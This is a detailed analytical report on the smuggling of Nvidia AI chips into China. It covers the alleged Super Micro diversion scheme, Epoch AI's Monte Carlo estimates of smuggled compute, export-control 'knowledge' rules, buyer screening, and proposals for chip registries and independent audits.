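To prepare for a US Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The US Attorney's Office calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

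Replicas can fool an inspector who only counts boxes and compares the stickers with a list. To detect them, the inspector can pick a few machines at random, have them switched on and read the identifiers stored in the chips, which the manufacturer can match with its own records. If the warehouse lacks the power to run a server, the inspector can at least open several and look for the processors, or take one away for testing.

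Keeping the servers in a warehouse was suspicious in itself. AI chips lose value as newer ones appear, and a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from servers in boxes. It would need a very good reason to still have thousands of them in storage months after delivery.

### How the defendants and companies have responded

Liaw denies the charges, and his lawyers declined to comment on the December indictment. Chang and Shao have not appeared in court to answer their charges.

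Super Micro said in a statement that "three rogue individuals" had subverted its compliance process and that it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025, The Straits Times reported. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, had written to stakeholders in March that the company had itself been deceived. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants.

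The prosecutors' account supports part of this defence. The conspirators would not have needed thousands of replicas if the compliance staff had been part of the scheme. But "rogue" does not fit a co-founder and board member well, and the compliance staff were delaying sales that he wanted to make. Super Micro also sold Company-1 more than $500 million worth of servers in three weeks, two months after it had stopped dealing with Megaspeed.

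The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of involvement (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. Huang told Congress in early December that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He also testified that Nvidia had trouble controlling diversion because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes how the chips are sold, but it is less persuasive for Megaspeed, which Nvidia knew well enough to blacklist. According to Fortune, Huang said Nvidia did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. If so, Nvidia's failure to find evidence is not very reassuring.

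Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and the indictment neither names her nor accuses her of wrongdoing. Blanche has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law, but the relationship gives outsiders a reason to want someone other than Nvidia to check what happened. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations.

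Megaspeed did not immediately respond to the December indictment. In November it said it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is carrying out an internal inquiry.

### Where the scheme could have been stopped

Super Micro had the first opportunity to check, before it shipped anything. Company-1 could forge a lease, but a large electricity supply is much harder to fake. At the Zheng price, $2.5 billion buys about 9,400 servers. An eight-chip H100 server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so running 9,400 of them would take over 90 megawatts, before cooling. The total would be of the same order of magnitude for B200 servers, since each draws more power but the money would buy fewer. Super Micro could have asked the local electricity company whether its customer had a connection anywhere near that size, and should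 have done so well before the orders reached billions of dollars.

Super Micro had another opportunity to investigate when Megaspeed was blocked in February 2025. The block covered only that company's name, and Shao allegedly had several others to order under. Super Micro could have checked whether the same people and money were behind its remaining customers. It would then have asked who was paying for a large order from an unfamiliar Japanese company, and the answer might have led back to Shao.

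Super Micro could have limited the damage from a failed check by splitting up the deliveries. It could have sent Company-1 a first batch in April 2025 and released the next only after somebody confirmed that the servers were running. Instead it audited the customer in August, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone. A proper test that month would have been too late to recover them, but it could have stopped later orders, and it would have exposed the replicas before anyone used them on the Commerce Department. For a proper test, Super Micro needed an auditor whom its sales managers could not choose and a rule that prevented those managers from lifting a compliance hold.

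The government of the country where Company-1 received the servers had evidence that neither Super Micro nor the US government could easily get. Its customs service could see declared Nvidia servers arriving and, later, unmarked boxes leaving for China. Officers could have compared the two sets of records or opened some of the boxes. They may not have had the power to hold the goods, because a breach of US export rules is not automatically an offence under local law. If no local law applied, they might have been able to do little more than tell the US government what they had found.

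## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Court cases and shipping records cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, so any estimate of the whole trade must include a guess about the rest. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's study of April 2026. Its median is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

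These figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analysts give each uncertain quantity a range, and a computer picks a random value from every range, works out the total and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and 90 per cent of the results lie inside the interval. The interval reflects the analysts' judgement about their inputs, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which comes from random sampling.

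A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and later be sold in China, so Epoch estimated the total number of smuggled chips twice, once from chips diverted from the supply chain and once from sales in China.

### Diverted chips, scaled up for undetected cases

Epoch first listed the diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 reported in indictments or press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two entries make up almost 90 per cent of the total: Super Micro, at 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, at 111,000. Hsu's company in Texas accounts for 1,776, and the smallest entry involves a student with six A100s.

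The simulation then discounts these numbers. For Super Micro, it draws a value between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers. For Megaspeed, it draws a value between zero and the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at the company's sites. To allow for false or exaggerated reports in general, it also treats only about 80 per cent of what is alleged as accurate.

Finally, it divides the remainder by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light. Epoch's median estimate of this rate is about 25 per cent, so each known chip represents roughly four diverted chips. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

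### Sellers in China, multiplied by what each sells

Epoch adapted its second method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Journalists can find dealers on China's grey market because the dealers want customers to find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11.

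For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers and a volume per seller of between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, give a total of 120,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumed that sellers whom reporters could find handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips, which would raise the total to about 146,000. The simulated totals are higher because a few very large sellers pull up the average.

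At least one such dealer was operating in 2025. The *Financial Times* found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached China in about three months, between April and July, while the US government was blocking sales of the H20. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million of that. Epoch estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that just over half were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

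If sales had continued at that rate all year, they would have come to about 176,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of Epoch's median of 480,000 for 2025. Both figures can be right only if the newspaper missed most of the trade. That is believable for an investigation that relied on sales contracts and interviews, but it is a substantial extrapolation.

The seller method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

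### Combining the two results

Epoch took a weighted average of random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the seller estimate because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and a draw from either tail pulls the average up.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because an unusually high draw from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but they may be related, since both methods depend partly on the same reporters and some of the same deals. Pooling the two sets of results without averaging them would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million, which probably reflects the evidence more fairly.

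The two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure, added a simulation for 2025, and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets, as Epoch recalculated them for comparison.

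| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch assumed fewer old A100s were smuggled in 2024 than CNAS did, and more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk did. The similar chip counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the three estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS number for 2024, and Epoch used several of the CNAS ranges.

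### The share of China's computing power

Epoch says the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic total at around 1.2 million. If another 660,000 were smuggled, they would make up about 35 per cent of China's total supply. The share would be about a fifth at the low end of Epoch's interval and well over half at the high end.

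That calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimated these at about a million H100-equivalents, more than any other single source, and China's total access at 2.8 million. Its smuggling estimate is about 16 per cent of that total, or 25 per cent without the rented chips. CNAS's median estimate was that smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent.

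A second ChinaTalk analysis also reached 2.8 million, by working backwards from the computing power Chinese AI models would need. The author estimated that the models would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that the whole fleet was 20 per cent utilised. At 30 per cent, the estimate would have been under 1.9 million, so this is only a loose check on the total.

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), published in November, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's numbers give a share of slightly over half. Stopping all smuggling would therefore remove a large part of China's supply, but Chinese developers could replace some of the lost chips by renting.

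### The detection rate

The detection rate has more influence on the diversion estimate than any other input. As an illustration, suppose that investigators know of 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If they have found 10 per cent of the trade, the total is 1.5 million. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 80 per cent it is about 190,000. The known cases are identical in all three calculations. (The 150,000 is close to what remains of Epoch's list after taking the middle of the range for the two largest cases and applying the 80 per cent accuracy figure.)

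Epoch's study gives the range it used as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The medians are almost the same, so the choice of range should hardly change the central estimate, but it does change the low end. In the illustration, a maximum of 60 per cent would raise the smallest total from 190,000 to 250,000.

Epoch chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 per cent and 33 per cent. It expects investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Super Micro investigation supports this. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing some returns at random. A random audit of chip buyers in South-East Asia would narrow Epoch's interval more than a better simulation would.

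The 25 per cent figure implies that 380,000 H100-equivalents were diverted unnoticed, if about 150,000 are known and the total is 530,000. That is equivalent to nearly three more schemes the size of the alleged Super Micro one. It would have sounded high in early 2025, but it sounds less so now that The Information has reported a claim, which Grunewald recounts, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and nobody has established how much the shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

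When a new case is discovered, investigators have found a larger share of the trade, so the updated total of known cases should be multiplied by less than four. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges. That increase is large for a single piece of news, but much less than four times the amount alleged.

### Unproven allegations and possible double counting

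Most of the cases on Epoch's list are still allegations. Epoch's lower limit for the Super Micro case is $1.25 billion, well above the $510 million that prosecutors specified. Epoch bases the higher number on a reasonable reading of the charge, in which prosecutors say that "most of the servers" the front company ordered went to China.

The Megaspeed entry is weaker because it is based on chips that an auditor could not find. According to Grunewald, Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of those chips. Huang has said the company "counted every one", but Nvidia has not published the count. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch's range of zero to 50,000 chips still seems about right.

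Epoch also treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, noting that Megaspeed and the front company in the Super Micro indictment appeared to be different businesses with different suppliers. But since December 2026 the Department of Justice has said that the defendants diverted servers "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", so some chips could be in both entries.

The link between the defendants doesn't prove that the same chips were counted twice. The 50,000 missing chips come from Megaspeed's own imports, whereas the front company ordered servers in its own name, and both sets could have gone to China separately. In the worst case, every Megaspeed chip on the list is a duplicate, and removing the entry would cut the known total from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The diversion estimate would fall by roughly 30 per cent, since the simulation already counts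 only about half of the Megaspeed chips on average. The combined estimate would fall by less, because the seller method does not use the Megaspeed case.

Gate of the Era may well have sold servers that came through the Super Micro scheme, so the two methods could count some of the same chips. This would not inflate Epoch's total, because Epoch averages the two estimates instead of adding them.

### Trade statistics and estimates for 2026

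Customs records offer a check that does not depend on informers or reporters. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch) compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If AI servers made up the whole gap, it would represent 75,000 to 100,000 chips, or about a fifth of Epoch's total chip count. But ordinary servers fall under the same customs category, and two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly.

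Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025. For 2026, the main source is *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that the smuggling visible in public trade statistics is worth $11 billion or more for the year. China's records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's records do, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went. China therefore counts a Taiwanese server that arrives through Malaysia as Taiwanese, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia.

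Nanos and colleagues accept that some of these machines are ordinary servers. But they infer that many contain AI chips, because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for a general-purpose server. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. If those were Blackwells, they would add about 550,000 H100-equivalents in less than a year, more than Epoch's median estimate for all of 2025.

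Licensed H200s probably explain little of this. They would also appear in Chinese records as Taiwanese goods, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales.

SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that is about 1.2 million H100s, ignoring the power used for cooling. This is close to the sum of Epoch's median through 2025 and the 550,000 for 2026, but the conversions are so rough that the agreement could be chance. The firm relies partly on private sources and sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the gigawatt figure as they can check Epoch's list. It also overstates the reliability of public trade data, which it calls "infallible", since smugglers often lie on customs forms. Even so,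 the 2026 numbers suggest that smuggling is growing, whereas Epoch thought in April that the exposure of several large operations might reduce it.

### What Nvidia has said

There was already evidence of smuggling when Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling in 2024, and Singapore had charged three people in February 2025 with fraud in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that Huang also pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. The weight didn't rule out smuggling, because smugglers were mostly moving much smaller servers and circuit boards, and freight companies carry two-tonne loads every day.

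Nvidia later shifted from disputing whether smuggling happened to disputing how much it mattered. It called the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at the hearing of repeatedly lying to the public and investors, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang denied that Nvidia had ever intentionally diverted its technology, according to The Korea Times'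 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of global computing power, but the same chips would be about a third of China's supply. "A drop in the bucket" is therefore defensible as a description of smuggling relative to Nvidia's worldwide business, but it is a poor description of the effect on China.

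## Screening buyers before the chips leave

Most smuggled chips are first sold in what looks like an ordinary sale, so the seller can often stop a diversion more easily than anyone later. It can refuse an order by email, but nobody is likely to recover servers once they reach China. How closely the seller must check a buyer depends largely on one legal definition.

### What a seller is taken to know

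US rules forbid a seller from going ahead with a sale when it has "knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowledge, and BIS can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. For example, a sales manager disregards known facts by shipping servers to a Thai customer after reading that they will go on to Shenzhen. Telling customers not to mention the final destination is wilful avoidance, which BIS calls "self-blinding".

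In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS says that a seller must inquire when it sees a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance which suggests that the goods may be going to the wrong user, use or place. If the seller can't find a good explanation and sells anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" of any violation that follows. A seller who sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says without verifying it.

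A seller with no red flag may take the customer's word, so *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) goes slightly too far in arguing that the law required the company to know its buyers. But few sellers of AI chips now have no red flags. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11, including that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, which is true of nearly every AI cloud company founded since, including legitimate ones. BIS also treats uncertainty about the final owner as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing equipment.

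A company can also be liable for what its employees know. This could matter to Super Micro, which says that rogue individuals deceived it. If Liaw, its co-founder, knew that the servers were going to China, BIS could attribute his knowledge to the company even if its compliance staff knew nothing. BIS has started to use the full definition of knowledge in its enforcement. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* describes a 2025 settlement that was based on awareness of a high probability, and calls it an escalation.

 
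BIS had foreshadowed the change with a $5.8 million settlement that August, according to the same article.

### One order, check by check

Suppose a two-year-old cloud company in Malaysia, with annual revenue of $3 million, orders 500 servers with eight H100s each, or 4,000 chips in total. At about $266,000 a server, the price in the Zheng case, the order would cost $133 million.

The seller first establishes who the buyer is and who owns it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends collecting the company's registration number and address, the names of its directors and major shareholders, and its ownership up to the ultimate parent. The seller should also check when the company was founded. The operators of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly shipped AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. They had formed the company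 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*). In the invented order, the buyer's only shareholder is a holding company that won't name its owners. BIS lists incomplete information about the ultimate parent as a red flag, so the seller already has to inquire.

Next, the seller compares every name with the Entity List and the other US lists of restricted parties. A newly formed front company will usually pass, because nobody has had time to list it. Looking for connections to listed companies is more useful, since the buyer may share an address with one or have senior managers who came from one. Commercial software can search corporate filings for such links, but it will miss owners who don't appear in its data. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)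 postpones until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. The delay matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for the chips anyway.

The third check is whether the order makes sense for the buyer. This order would cost 44 years of the company's revenue, so somebody else must be paying, and the seller should ask who. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the 500 servers need 5 megawatts, and another 30 per cent for cooling and other equipment brings the total to 6.5 megawatts. The data centre named in the order has a 2-megawatt connection, which is enough for about 150 servers but not for the other 350, which contain 2,800 chips.

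BIS treats it as a red flag when a site of any size does not confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. It separately recommends extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, mainly because they could rent a lot of computing power to Chinese developers. A seller who examined only those large sites would miss this order, and a front company is more likely to have too little power than more than it needs.

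The seller then asks for a signed end-user statement. It should state the installation address, the headquarters of the end user and its parent, and whether the buyer will use the servers, resell them or rent them out. BIS also advises getting a written statement from the data centre that the customer may operate there and that the site can run the machines. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that people planning a diversion will not admit it on a certificate, so the seller has to corroborate what they sign. To check these documents, the seller could ask the electricity company about the site's connection and visit the site, or send an independent auditor.

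A cloud company's answer about renting now also affects whether the sale needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. This limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than a fifth of this order. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to implement the rule worldwide.

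The same rule requires a licence for the invented order, no matter who rents the servers, because the buyer is in Malaysia and hasn't shown that it has a US parent. The rule exempts US-owned buyers, but sellers must report any sales made to them. Those sales deserve attention too, since Hsu's front company was in Houston.

Before shipment, the seller compares the licence, purchase order, invoice and export declaration to check that the parties, quantities and destinations match. After shipment, it can also compare them with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. Warning signs include a freight forwarder listed as the end user and payment from a company, perhaps in Hong Kong, that isn't listed as a recipient. Prosecutors found both in the ALX case.

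The seller may ship if it resolves every red flag. If it can't, BIS tells it either to refrain from the sale or to submit all the information and wait for an answer. Delivering 150 servers and holding the rest until the site has a bigger connection would fix the power problem, but it would leave the hidden owner and the Hong Kong payment unexplained, and those are good reasons to refuse the whole order. The seller should also report the order to BIS, although the guidance doesn't require it, because a refused buyer can take a better-prepared story to a competitor.

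### How much deception each check withstands

Avellar and Grunewald rate how well the checks work against state-backed buyers, commercial buyers using shell companies, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. A "low" rating means a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat the check. "Medium" means the check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated adversary can evade it. They reserve "high" for methods that are hard for any of these adversaries to evade, and give it to none of the checks below. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests.

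| Check | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and obscure corporate structures |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | A front company with a plausible business |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Medium | Owners missing from the available data |
| Independent audits of those checks | Medium | Sellers that fail to report large customers |

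The smuggling cases broadly fit these ratings. Hsu got an order past Lenovo with false statements about the end user, but English's certificates failed once the supplier and chip maker tried to verify the customer independently.

Checking the electricity supply should work better than the "low" rating for line of business suggests, if the seller gets the information from the electricity company. But a buyer with a real 7-megawatt site could use that site to justify similar orders from three suppliers, each of which would find enough power for its own servers. Somebody has to add up the orders, and BIS is better placed to do so than any of the sellers. None of these checks is much use when a senior person at the supplier is helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

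### Liability after a resale

Suppose the same 500 servers go from a server builder to a distributor, then to a reseller, and then to the Malaysian company. The builder may know nothing about the holding company or the Hong Kong deposit. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they have "knowledge" of an intended diversion. Each resale therefore makes it harder to prove a case against the original seller, because someone else sees the suspicious facts.

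The foreign reseller is liable under US law too. BIS can impose civil penalties on it without another government's help, but a criminal case generally requires an arrest and extradition. Investigators tracing the servers may also need company records that they can't get without the local government's cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks are practical mainly for finding direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which leaves out much of the trade through resellers.

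The original seller keeps some responsibility. A large order from a distributor that won't name the end user is a red flag, so the builder should ask questions before shipping. A later repair request can be another red flag if the builder has reason to think the machine's owner never had the required licence. BIS warns suppliers to resolve that doubt before they service or upgrade the equipment.

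### Who gains from a sale and who pays for diversion

Critics doubt that companies will look hard for reasons to turn business away. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) calls for stronger due diligence laws after what it describes as a clear failure by the industry. If a server builder earns 10 per cent on the invented order, it would lose $13 million immediately by refusing, while accepting would hurt it only if the servers were diverted, investigators found out, and the government could show that the builder knew enough to be liable. The suppliers appear as the deceived parties in the Hsu and Zheng cases, and no company is a defendant in the Super Micro case.

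Nvidia's chief executive disputes that his company neglects smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that a global team evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls. Huang said he had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, since Nvidia can't search a Malaysian reseller's warehouse or force the reseller to open its bank records.

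Huang's defence of past sales is weaker. He said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. But a seller that believed its customer can still have broken the rules if it avoided facts that would have changed its mind, and Huang's statement doesn't settle whether Nvidia did that with Megaspeed.

*Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips and toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Some of the excluded companies are probably honest, so the size of the cut does not measure earlier diversion. But Nvidia evidently had the power to demand more from buyers, and it did so years after the controls began.

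### Stricter duties, approved resellers and independent auditors

One remedy is to hold sellers to a stricter standard. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" test to the definition of knowledge, which would have made it easier to penalise a seller for missing warning signs that a reasonable seller would have noticed. The current definition still depends on the seller's awareness that a problem was highly probable. A broader standard would help against careless sellers, but could also lead cautious ones to drop legitimate small customers because they are new.

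Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrower duty, under which sellers would run enhanced checks on high-risk sales and submit a signed report to BIS. They suggest using red flags to define high risk, but a seller that overlooks a red flag will also skip the enhanced check. Their audit proposal uses a better trigger, a fixed number of chips bought within 12 months. BIS could compare the reports with licences and shipping records, and ask about any large customer without a report. If it totalled purchases across all sellers, it could also catch a buyer using one electricity connection to justify several orders.

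Nvidia and the server builders could also sell only through approved resellers that agree to name each end user, record serial numbers and accept audits. Morrison Foerster recommends audit and termination rights for data centre operators' contracts, and similar terms would suit resellers. These requirements would give the original seller some of the information it now loses at each resale. Approval can't replace continued checking, however, since Super Micro would have been near the top of almost any list of trusted suppliers in 2024.

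The most developed proposal is for independent auditors. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* describes a plan, written with Onni Aarne, that would require importers of AI chips to hire a private audit firm. BIS would accredit the firms, approve their audit plans and penalise firms that failed to carry them out. Accounting firms, inspection companies and manufacturers could apply for accreditation. The auditors would mainly visit data centres after delivery, but Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review the seller's checks on its customers.

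One argument for private auditors is that BIS has few staff. It has one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled products. Grunewald estimates that a team of three could set up the auditor programme in two to five months, and that running it would then take 6 to 14 full-time staff.

About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That is 420 visits in six months, which would be enough only if nearly all the chips were in a few hundred data centres. If visits were proportional to size, a site with the 4,000 chips in the invented order would receive between one and two visits in that time.

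Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $10,000 a year for the hypothetical order. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending qualified people to a foreign data centre to examine servers. Even at ten times the price, the buyer would pay only $100,000 a year to have $133 million of equipment audited.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than cost. An importer that chooses and pays its own auditor will prefer a lenient one, and Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor for Company-1. BIS's power to penalise a firm for ignoring its audit plan would not apply to a firm that made every required visit but asked no difficult questions. BIS could assign the auditors itself, with importers still paying, and send its own officers to repeat a small random sample of the inspections.

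Grunewald suggests that BIS could make the audits a licence condition, or exempt buyers from needing a licence if they hire an approved auditor. Until November 2026, licence conditions would have missed most locally owned buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, because they didn't need a licence. Now that they do, BIS can make an independent audit a condition of the sale.

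## Inspecting chips after export

An inspector at a data centre in Malaysia can tell whether chips are missing only by comparing the chips there with a list of what should be there, and nobody has a complete list. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. Malaysia's government has even less information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 1 December that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

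### What a registry must record

In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (July 2023), Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed a registry of controlled chips. Sellers would register each chip with BIS under the unique identifier it receives at the factory, and would report second-hand sales and any chips destroyed or lost. CNAS later suggested that a duty to notify BIS of each export, reexport and change of ownership could serve as the legal basis. It thinks BIS could impose this duty under its existing powers.

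Each registry entry should list the chip's identifier, its owner, its address and the company that physically holds it, since many owners keep their servers in somebody else's data centre. It should also record repairs, or a chip returned to the manufacturer will look like a diverted one. The registry should cover sales inside the United States too. Hsu's first order was passed off as a domestic sale, so a list of exports would have left out those chips and no inspector abroad would have looked for them.

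Data centres with BIS's "validated end-user" status, a standing approval to receive controlled goods, must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending these duties to every reseller in Asia would be harder, and smugglers would not report their sales. The registry could still expose them, because a chip sold without a report stays registered to its last declared owner, who must produce it when an inspector asks.

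### A visit, from the sample to the report

Suppose the seller in the hypothetical Malaysian order resolved its doubts and delivered all 500 servers, which contain 4,000 chips. The inspector draws a random sample from the registry, so the company can't choose which machines to show. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the people who will meet the inspector.

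On arrival, the inspector checks those people's identities. In the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. The inspector then finds each sampled machine, compares its serial numbers with the registry, looks for signs that somebody has moved a label, and checks that the machine works. To rule out replicas, the inspector can verify a chip's identity using the secret key stored in its hardware. This takes longer than reading a label, so an inspector short of time could do it for only some of the sample. The final report lists every discrepancy and includes photographs marked with the time and place.

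Inspections are more reliable at short notice. With a month's warning, a company could borrow servers, bring some back from China or prepare replicas, but it could do much less in a day. Asking for documents before each visit gives the company some warning, so BIS should collect inventories routinely.

BIS seldom makes surprise checks. It notifies the foreign government, the company or both, then arranges a date through the US embassy, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). The visiting officer recommends a rating of "favorable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check.

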